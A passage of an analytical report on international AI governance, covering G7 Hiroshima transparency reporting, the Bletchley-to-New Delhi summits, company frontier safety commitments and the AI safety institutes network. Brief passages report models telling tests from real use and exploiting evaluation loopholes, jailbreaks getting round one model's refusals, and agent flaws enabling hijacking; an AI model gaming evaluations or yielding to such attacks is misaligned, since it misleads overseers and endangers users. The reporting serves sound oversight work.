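Later G7 presidencies kept the process going. Italy's presidency produced the Trento request, and the leaders' communiqué from that year's summit in Apulia reaffirmed it. The first reports came in during Canada's presidency in 2025. During France's presidency in 2026, the year of the Evian summit, the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. The new form is simpler, covers AI agents, and has different questions for companies that develop models, those that build applications on them, and those that only use them.

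The OECD's list of published reports at the end of November 2026 breaks down as follows.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organisations new to the scheme | 25 | 19 |
| From Japan | 9 | 8 |
| From the United States | 7 | 7 |
| From France | 0 | 10 |
| From other countries | 9 | 10 |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Nine did not report again. They include Amazon, the Japanese technology companies SoftBank and Preferred Networks, and the Israeli model developer AI21. All nine had gone more than a year without reporting, though their old reports were still on the list. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have never filed a report.

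All the growth in 2026 came from newcomers, and ten of the nineteen were French. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Jus Mundi, a legal search company. The only newcomer known mainly for building large language models is Cohere, from Canada. The OECD partly intended this mix, since it had designed version 2.0 to attract smaller firms and companies that use AI without developing it. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how much the scheme covers frontier AI.

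Pledges are an even poorer guide to who uses the reporting framework. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* records that thirteen companies promised to take part at the first launch. All thirteen filed reports in 2025, though Amazon was six months late. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank, made the same promise for version 2.0, but six months later only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list.

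### What analysts found in the reports

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. It found that larger technology companies had more advanced ways of assessing society-wide risks, and that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The most informative finding is that use of watermarks and similar tools, which action 7 of the code recommends, was still limited beyond some large firms almost two years after the code appeared (OECD, 2025). The reports can therefore reveal where companies are not following the code.

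Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI field and conducted interviews. They had trouble comparing the reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, one mainly described a specific model, and ten mixed the two. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. The organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, so a reader cannot tell how well the tests work.

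The form was partly at fault, because a question that begins "Does your organization" is easy to answer with a yes and some generalities. But Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which could have said the most, sometimes gave less detail than others and referred readers to their own published documents.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also notes that the reports vary widely and that companies often cited EU legislation as a guide to their AI governance. Those citations make it harder to credit the G7 code with any good practice the reports describe.

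Version 2.0 of the form has more structured questions, which should make responses easier to compare. Some answer options mention specific areas of risk, and one question invites organisations to describe where their systems could pose an intolerable risk. But *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that a company can complete the form without naming any AI risk it faces or matching any safeguard to a risk. The paper suggests that companies report against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 practices in the risk management framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

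### Anthropic's report as an example

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer to the company's Transparency Hub, a part of its website, and most contain nothing else. Anthropic answers the question of how it classifies risks with the name of one section of the hub, and the five detailed questions on information security, including the one about insider threats, with the names of two more. The other three answers are a "yes" to using incident reports, a few lines on staff training, and a paragraph on how users learn that they are dealing with an AI.

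Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims. The company states that it publishes a system card (a document on a model's abilities and test results) or an addendum with every model release, and anyone can compare the releases with the cards. Its claim to be a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is just as easy to confirm. But outsiders can't confirm from the report that all staff receive security training every year, or that the company keeps proper records of how it handled incidents.

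It's also hard to tell what Anthropic reported in April 2025, because it can edit the hub at any time. By mid-2026, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page included a passage on complying with SB 53, a Californian bill on frontier AI that was not yet law when the company filed. Anthropic tags the same passage as relevant to the G7 code, the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit, and a separate Seoul business pledge.

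A form like this can miss a large lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The lapse began after Anthropic filed its 2025 report, so it doesn't make that report false. But OECD staff do not test companies' answers and would have been very unlikely to find it. It became public because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report in August 2026.

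OpenAI put more effort into its form. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives long, detailed written answers, reporting for example that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined its GPT-4o model before launch. This is far more convenient for readers, although for many of the details the company cites system cards and web pages that were already public.

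### Does reporting change what companies do?

Filling in the form may change how a company works even before anyone reads the result. Engineers, lawyers and executives have to agree on who is responsible for what to answer the 39 questions, and they may find that some responsibilities belong to nobody. Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified roles and improved communication between these groups. Once the reports are public, customers can compare suppliers and smaller firms can copy better practices from larger ones. If enough companies answer the same questions, they may also settle on common terms and tests, which would make later regulation easier to write.

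Most of this is still a prediction. The direct evidence comes from companies that volunteered and have an interest in the scheme looking worthwhile. The eleven participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers belong to the same self-selected group. Outside pressure also seems weak. About half of the people whom Bogen and colleagues surveyed knew of the framework but not in any detail. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it could penalise honesty and put companies off. They may be right, but a company has little to gain from improving its reports without some way to tell good ones from bad.

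The behaviour of the biggest developers does not suggest that reporting restrains them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had filed Hiroshima reports, but Meta had not. The comparison covers only four companies and relies on an organisation that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, and the G7 code never included a promise to pause. Still, if reporting had made companies more reluctant to loosen their safety policies, one would expect to see some difference between Meta and the other three.

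The charge of repackaging looks mostly right for frontier developers but is less fair to everyone else. Bogen and colleagues found that smaller organisations tended to answer within the form because they had fewer published documents to link to. The scheme therefore probably produces the most new information about companies whose models are least relevant to the dangers listed in action 1.

Sixteen organisations have now reported twice, so researchers should soon be able to get better evidence by looking for changes between their two reports. The new questionnaire will make this harder, because some answers may differ only because the questions changed. The OECD will use reports submitted by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

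### Durability and substance

By the end of 2025, the process had lasted well for something without a treaty. Italy and Canada had each taken it over from the previous presidency, and it had continued after five of the seven national leaders who met at Hiroshima (those of Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany) had left office. The OECD, a permanent organisation, ran the questionnaire. Nobody yet knew whether companies would report more than once.

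The Hiroshima Process had little substance at that point. It created no legal obligations and gave no government access to a model. It had produced one modest finding, on watermarking, that companies had reason not to advertise. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues were still recommending that governments consider using the reports in procurement and funding decisions.

By late 2026 there is better evidence that the scheme will last. Nearly two-thirds of the first reporters have filed again, a fourth presidency has relaunched the scheme, and the four largest frontier developers in it have stayed. The loss of Amazon and the missing pledges show how easily a company can stop, or never start, without visible consequences. The scheme's substance has hardly changed, and the relaunch may have weakened it slightly for frontier AI by aiming the form at companies that only use other people's models.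 In 2027 the presidency passes to the United States, where most of the developers the code was written for are based.

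## What did the Bletchley summit start, and how much of it lasted?

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, governments promised to keep meeting, backed a scientific report, agreed with companies to test new models, and pressed developers to publish safety policies. The meetings and the report are still continuing in late 2026. Companies made the strongest promise of the series at the second summit, where they said they would not build or release a model whose risks they could not control, but the largest of those companies have since weakened that promise.

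### What governments agreed in November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, a far wider group than the G7. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China's agreement to this statement was probably the summit's main diplomatic achievement, since China has stayed outside the Hiroshima Process.

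The declaration committed its signatories to very little. They agreed to study the risks together and each develop policies to deal with them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the declaration is low on obligation, precision and delegation. The signatories said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and New Zealand signed in October of that year.

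On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU discussed testing with developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists no Chinese government body or company. The governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing models before and after release, and to share the results where safe. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The new AI safety institutes became responsible for the testing.

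All the countries present also welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report. Britain's technology ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it.

In its summary as chair, the UK government also listed bolder ideas that participants had raised and agreed to revisit at later summits. These included making companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and presuming that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous until proven safe. Some participants also wanted governments to test models early in training instead of waiting for a finished product. It is fair to judge the later summits against this list because the ideas came from the participants themselves.

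### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Main themes | Who signed | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
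| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing the benefits of AI | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Leaders signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ten countries that signed the declaration were the same ten that had agreed on testing at Bletchley. China did not sign the declaration, but Ritchie and colleagues note that it did not rule out taking part in future.

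At Seoul, countries also agreed to develop proposals on severe AI risks for discussion before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This is the closest the series has come to taking up the bolder ideas from Bletchley.

The French summit that followed was about jobs, investment, energy use and access to AI as much as about danger, and its closing statement contained no agreed proposals on severe risks. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. The Americans found it too meddlesome, while British officials said it was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. With such opposed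 objections, the statement was not going to continue the work begun at Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that Paris had "revealed deep fractures" and that the series might no longer play the role its founders intended.

India's summit was much larger than Bletchley's, which about 150 people attended. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a trade article, reports that hundreds of thousands attended and more than 100 countries sent representatives. It quotes one participant who called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States, Britain and Russia, according to ThePrint (2026), an Indian news site. The first count of endorsers was 86 countries plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's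 *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration these governments signed contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary schemes such as one to pool research capabilities. *AI Impact Summit highlights calls for research and regulation* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States does not support global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the declaration, presumably because it did not consider the declaration a form of global governance.

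The number of signatories is therefore a misleading measure of how well the summit series is doing. Three times as many countries signed at New Delhi as at Bletchley, but they were agreeing that AI's benefits should reach everyone, which is easier to accept than a warning of catastrophe. I still think the American signature counts for something, because after Paris the United States, where most frontier developers are based, might well have stopped coming.

 

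Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs and has put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge. The summit's first priority is prosperity and progress for all, and its second is "trustworthy, responsible and safe" use of AI, so safety is back on the agenda but not at the top. The Swiss also want to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). After four summits the series still has no secretariat, so each host has been free to choose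 a new subject.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The scientific report has changed much less than the summits. Bengio's team released an interim version at the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates that October and November, and a second full edition in February 2026.

Governments nominate advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) but do not write it. A writing team of more than 30 people drafts the chapters, and outside specialists review them. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The companies that commented included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations.

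The member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve each summary for policymakers line by line, which takes a long time but makes it awkward for them to disown the result. Bengio's report needs no such approval, so it is quicker to produce and no single country can veto it, but governments are also free to ignore it.

Britain appears to pay for most of the work. It commissioned the report, the Crown owns the copyright, and nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat work at Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The other five are at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. British support continued after the change of government in July 2024, but a single budget decision in London could probably end the report or leave it needing a new sponsor.

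The best evidence that the report has lasted is the list of nominees to its 2026 panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member. Every country represented at Bletchley except the United States is on the list, and Mexico and New Zealand have joined. Bengio has said that the American government commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The report still came out on time without the backing of its most important government, and China still took part.

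The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel. This narrower subject is closer to Bletchley's original concern, which the summits were then moving away from.

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models now more often distinguish between a test and real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testers could therefore miss a dangerous capability. The governments and companies that agreed on testing at Bletchley in 2023 had assumed that it would improve with investment.

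Government decisions that rest on the report are hard to find. The Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition that drew attention to danger thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments, under which a developer promises in advance what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Later that month his government hosted a summit whose declaration contained no concrete commitments. In an interview with Transformer before the summit, Yoshua Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which left it to policymakers to act next.

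### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and three were Chinese.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main provisions. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. It would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

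A company might decide that none of its models may give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability, and if a model has it, the company adds filters and tighter security and checks whether they work. If they don't, the company stops. Anthropic had published a policy along these lines in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed before the Seoul summit. At Seoul, the other companies promised to publish their own before the summit in France.

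The research group METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published the frameworks they promised. Around the time of the Paris summit, eleven of the twenty had done so, including xAI, whose document was only a draft. IBM and Samsung had published related material that did not address severe risks as they had promised, and seven companies had published nothing. By December 2025 METR had added only Nvidia, bringing the total to twelve. METR still listed nothing from Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, or any of the three Chinese signatories: Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

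Compliance looks worse on a stricter count by The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, which checked the sixteen original signatories against everything they had promised. It found that six had complied in full, four in part, and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In its press release, The Midas Project (2025) named Meta and xAI among those that fell short, although both had published a document.

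The deadline seems to have had an effect. Nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after Seoul, several of them in the last days before Paris. The EU was drafting a code of practice for general-purpose models at the same time, so some companies may have needed such a document anyway. But the cluster just before Paris is hard to explain unless some companies cared about the voluntary deadline.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint was that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety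 frameworks* (2025) proposes outside reviewers as a remedy and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

### How the promise to stop became conditional

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Outsiders later learned of the lapse in its bioweapon filters from one of those reports.

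The change has a serious argument behind it. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful one will build the same dangerous capability a few months later. But the Seoul commitments were a possible answer to that problem, because twenty companies made the same promise at once. When each company makes stopping conditional on what its rivals do, none of them has to stop first.

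OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from their pledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that some of the four companies cited conditions that depended on competitors.

Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is arguable. The promise not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold has no exception for competition, but the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they explain the reasons publicly. Nobody has authority to decide whether a change breaches the commitments. Companies can also revise their policies as often as they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

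The same index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. For their safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Two other signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral, got a D- and an F. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign, also got a D- and an F. So few companies prove little, but signing without publishing a framework doesn't seem to have raised a company's grade. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need.

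### Were the summits mainly for show?

Critics can make a strong case against the summits from the summits' own documents. At Bletchley, participants agreed to revisit legally binding commitments, proof of safety before release, and government testing during training. None of the three later declarations adopted any of these. Instead, the event itself grew, as did the announcements that companies and ministers made there. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes a week that was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". On this view, the summits may even have done harm by letting governments appear active while companies wrote their own rules.

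Defenders reply that international agreement usually starts with repeated meetings and shared facts. According to Ritchie and colleagues, nobody disputed that Bletchley had begun "an iterative process of consensus-building". China and the United States had not previously discussed frontier risks in a setting like this, and nobody could reasonably have expected a treaty within three years.

The defenders seem right about the report, which gives officials in Nairobi and Jakarta the same evidence as officials in London. Their argument about consensus is weaker, because governments agreed more clearly about the dangers of frontier AI in 2023 than in any summit text they have signed since. An iterative process should have made that agreement clearer over time.

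The best argument against the charge that the summits were only for show is that new laws increasingly build on the companies' frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues point out. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Legislators in California and the EU have thus partly carried out one of the bolder ideas from Bletchley, which was to give voluntary commitments legal force. The summits deserve some of the credit because they helped turn a practice of three companies into an industry norm that legislators could write into law, but not all of it, since the practice began before the Seoul summit.

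### Durability and substance

At the end of 2025, the summit series had lasted but still looked fragile. Three countries had hosted summits, India was preparing a fourth, and the series had outlasted changes of government in Britain and the United States. But both governments had rejected the most recent declaration, and nobody knew whether the United States would sign another. The scientific report had kept to its schedule and still had its funding, though its ability to survive the loss of a major backer was untested.

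The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were the summits' most substantial result at that point. Twelve companies had said publicly which dangers would make them hold back a model, and nine of them had not done so before Seoul. The governments' declarations had created no obligations, and the report had presented findings but had not visibly changed any decisions.

The series has become more durable since then. The United States signed at New Delhi, the report continued after the American withdrawal, and there are hosts up to 2028. But the series also has more competition, and governments that want to discuss AI no longer depend on it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that, within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, the G7 brought AI executives to its leaders' meeting at Evian, the UN convened all its members in Geneva to discuss AI, and China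 prepared its own conference in Shanghai.

Companies' frameworks now have some legal backing, which they lacked at Seoul, but the promise to stop is much weaker at the companies most likely to need it. Governments have added nothing comparable through the summits. The gap between summits has also grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and will be sixteen before Geneva. If an AI emergency happens after February 2026, governments will have to wait until June 2027 to discuss it at a summit, unless they take it up elsewhere.

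## What does the network of AI safety institutes do?

The Network brings together ten government offices to agree on how to test advanced AI models. Since November 2024 it has published three joint testing exercises and one guidance document. It has no authority over developers. Two of its members, Britain and the United States, have also tested some models before release, but under their own agreements with the companies rather than through the Network. In 2025, findings from that work led a developer to fix specific flaws.

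### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Biden administration announced an American one the same week. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, formally established the American institute in February 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI had given the institute its first tasks, including work on standards for safe and secure AI.

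Neither institute was established by its own law, so either government could probably close its institute without asking the legislature. In June 2026 the US House science committee approved a bill to establish the American institute in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would still have to pass both chambers of Congress.

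The British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. The American institute gets $10 million, roughly an eighth as much, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. The US therefore spends far less on testing than Britain does, even though most of the leading developers are American.

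| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | November 2023 | Announced November 2023, established February 2024 |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| Law of its own | None | None; a bill is in Congress |
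| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements |

Both institutes need a company's consent to see its models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to their models before and after release, but Jackson notes that these were not legally binding. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports.

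### Testing models before release

To have a model tested before release, a company gives the institute temporary access to the unfinished version. Institute staff ask the model difficult questions, give it practical tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer system, and try to get it to do things it should refuse. They report their findings to the company, which decides how to respond.

Britain began testing models before the United States did. In a post on X that Jackson quotes, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. The British and American governments had agreed that April to develop tests together, and late in the year they published joint results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. NIST described the work as joint pre-deployment testing.

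The testers compared both models with earlier ones on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. In the American hacking tests, o1 solved every challenge that any of the comparison models had solved, plus three others that involved cryptography. American staff also tested the upgraded Sonnet with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In most cases, Sonnet gave answers that it should have withheld. Other models of the time had the same weakness, and Sonnet was released despite it.

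A year later, the two institutes' work had a more direct effect. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser for the user. An attacker could have combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents to take control of computers the agent could reach during a session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day and that British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. This account is specific, but it comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking responsive.

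Britain and the United States ran another joint exercise in 2026, which appears in NIST's list of announcements.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network grew out of a statement of intent on cooperation in the science of AI safety, which ten countries and the EU signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but take part only through the EU. Kenya joined without having signed, and China has never been a member.

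The members differ more than the Network's original name suggests. Some run an institute on the British model, but the European Commission's AI Office also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has legal powers to evaluate those models, and the British and American institutes do not.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out four areas of work:

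- research on the risks and abilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint exercises
- shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results
- help for countries at all levels of development to take part

All four include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members only "plan" to do these things. A member could therefore keep its research to itself or skip every joint test without breaking a promise.

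The Network can't make companies hand over models or delay releases, and it can't make members disclose results. Its founding statement gave it no budget, staff or laboratory. Companies promised at Bletchley to support independent testing, but they made that promise to governments, a year before the Network existed.

### The joint testing exercises

The United States, Britain and Singapore led the Network's first testing exercise, which it presented at its launch. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. The main lesson was that small differences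 in how institutes ran a test could change the results. This was a sensible problem to start with, because institutes can't safely use each other's findings if they get different scores from the same model.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow their safety rules equally well in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as other participants. The group tested two open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The ten languages included English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and the prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

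Both a language model and human readers graded the answers. The safeguards and the automatic grader were both more reliable in some languages than in others. Many testers now save money by using one AI model to grade another's answers, but a grader that works well in English may miss a dangerous answer in Telugu. The participants concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

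The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) again names Britain, Singapore and Japan as leaders. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

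For this exercise, the members tested a mix of open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They were more interested in how to run such tests than in how the models scored. Agents are harder to test because the results also depend on the tools and software around the model.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States among the participants in the third exercise, and the Australian list for the second omits it too. Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, which announces both reports, counts ten countries, but the UK and Australian lists name the same nine members. The Australian Department of Industry recorded that the Americans attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver that month, so they had not left the Network, but they seem to have been doing less of the shared work.

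These three exercises were meant to find out why testers get different answers, and all of them produced useful observations about that. None was a safety check on a model about to be released or an international inspection of frontier AI.

### How "safety" left the names

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain became the first country to drop "safety" from its institute's name, when technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Cronica Web's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'* reports that the institute would stop working on bias and free speech and concentrate on the most serious risks. It presents the change as part of an effort to get closer to the Trump administration. The narrower focus did not reduce the institute's original work on frontier AI.

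In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the country's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role was largely unchanged, and that it would still evaluate models, write guidance and make voluntary agreements with developers. Its survival had been far from certain, because Trump had already repealed the Biden order that gave the institute its first tasks.

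In December 2025, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

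People can read the renaming as a retreat. The founding statement referred to understanding the risks of advanced AI "in order to minimize harm". A year later, British ministers talked about trust, adoption and new jobs. The Network's later guidance also leaves out several of the kinds of test most directly related to danger.

The other reading is that the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name to keep the United States involved. The timing supports this. The United States had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier and had apparently missed two joint exercises. It then hosted the meeting that settled the new name, and its draft guidance became the starting point for the Network's. No member has said publicly that the United States asked for the change, so this remains an inference.

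The US government described its aims for the Network in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which says CAISI's participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI would also "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the group. Every member presumably pursues its own interests, and there is nothing wrong with saying so. The same announcement credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name, which suggests that the administration had come to see the Network as worth taking credit for.

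The second reading explains the timing better, and the first exaggerates how much the Network lost. The Network had never run a programme for finding dangerous models, so it had none to abandon. The British institute went on testing for dangerous abilities under its own new name. It is less clear whether the other members got much in return, because keeping the United States in the Network did not guarantee them access to American models.

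### What the 2026 guidance asks of an evaluator

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement from San Diego, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are basic good practice, such as stating what a test is for, describing it well enough for others to repeat it, and reporting how uncertain the result is. One less routine point is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, which was also the subject of the second exercise.

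The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with its full guidance, *Best Practice*, in July, when its members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

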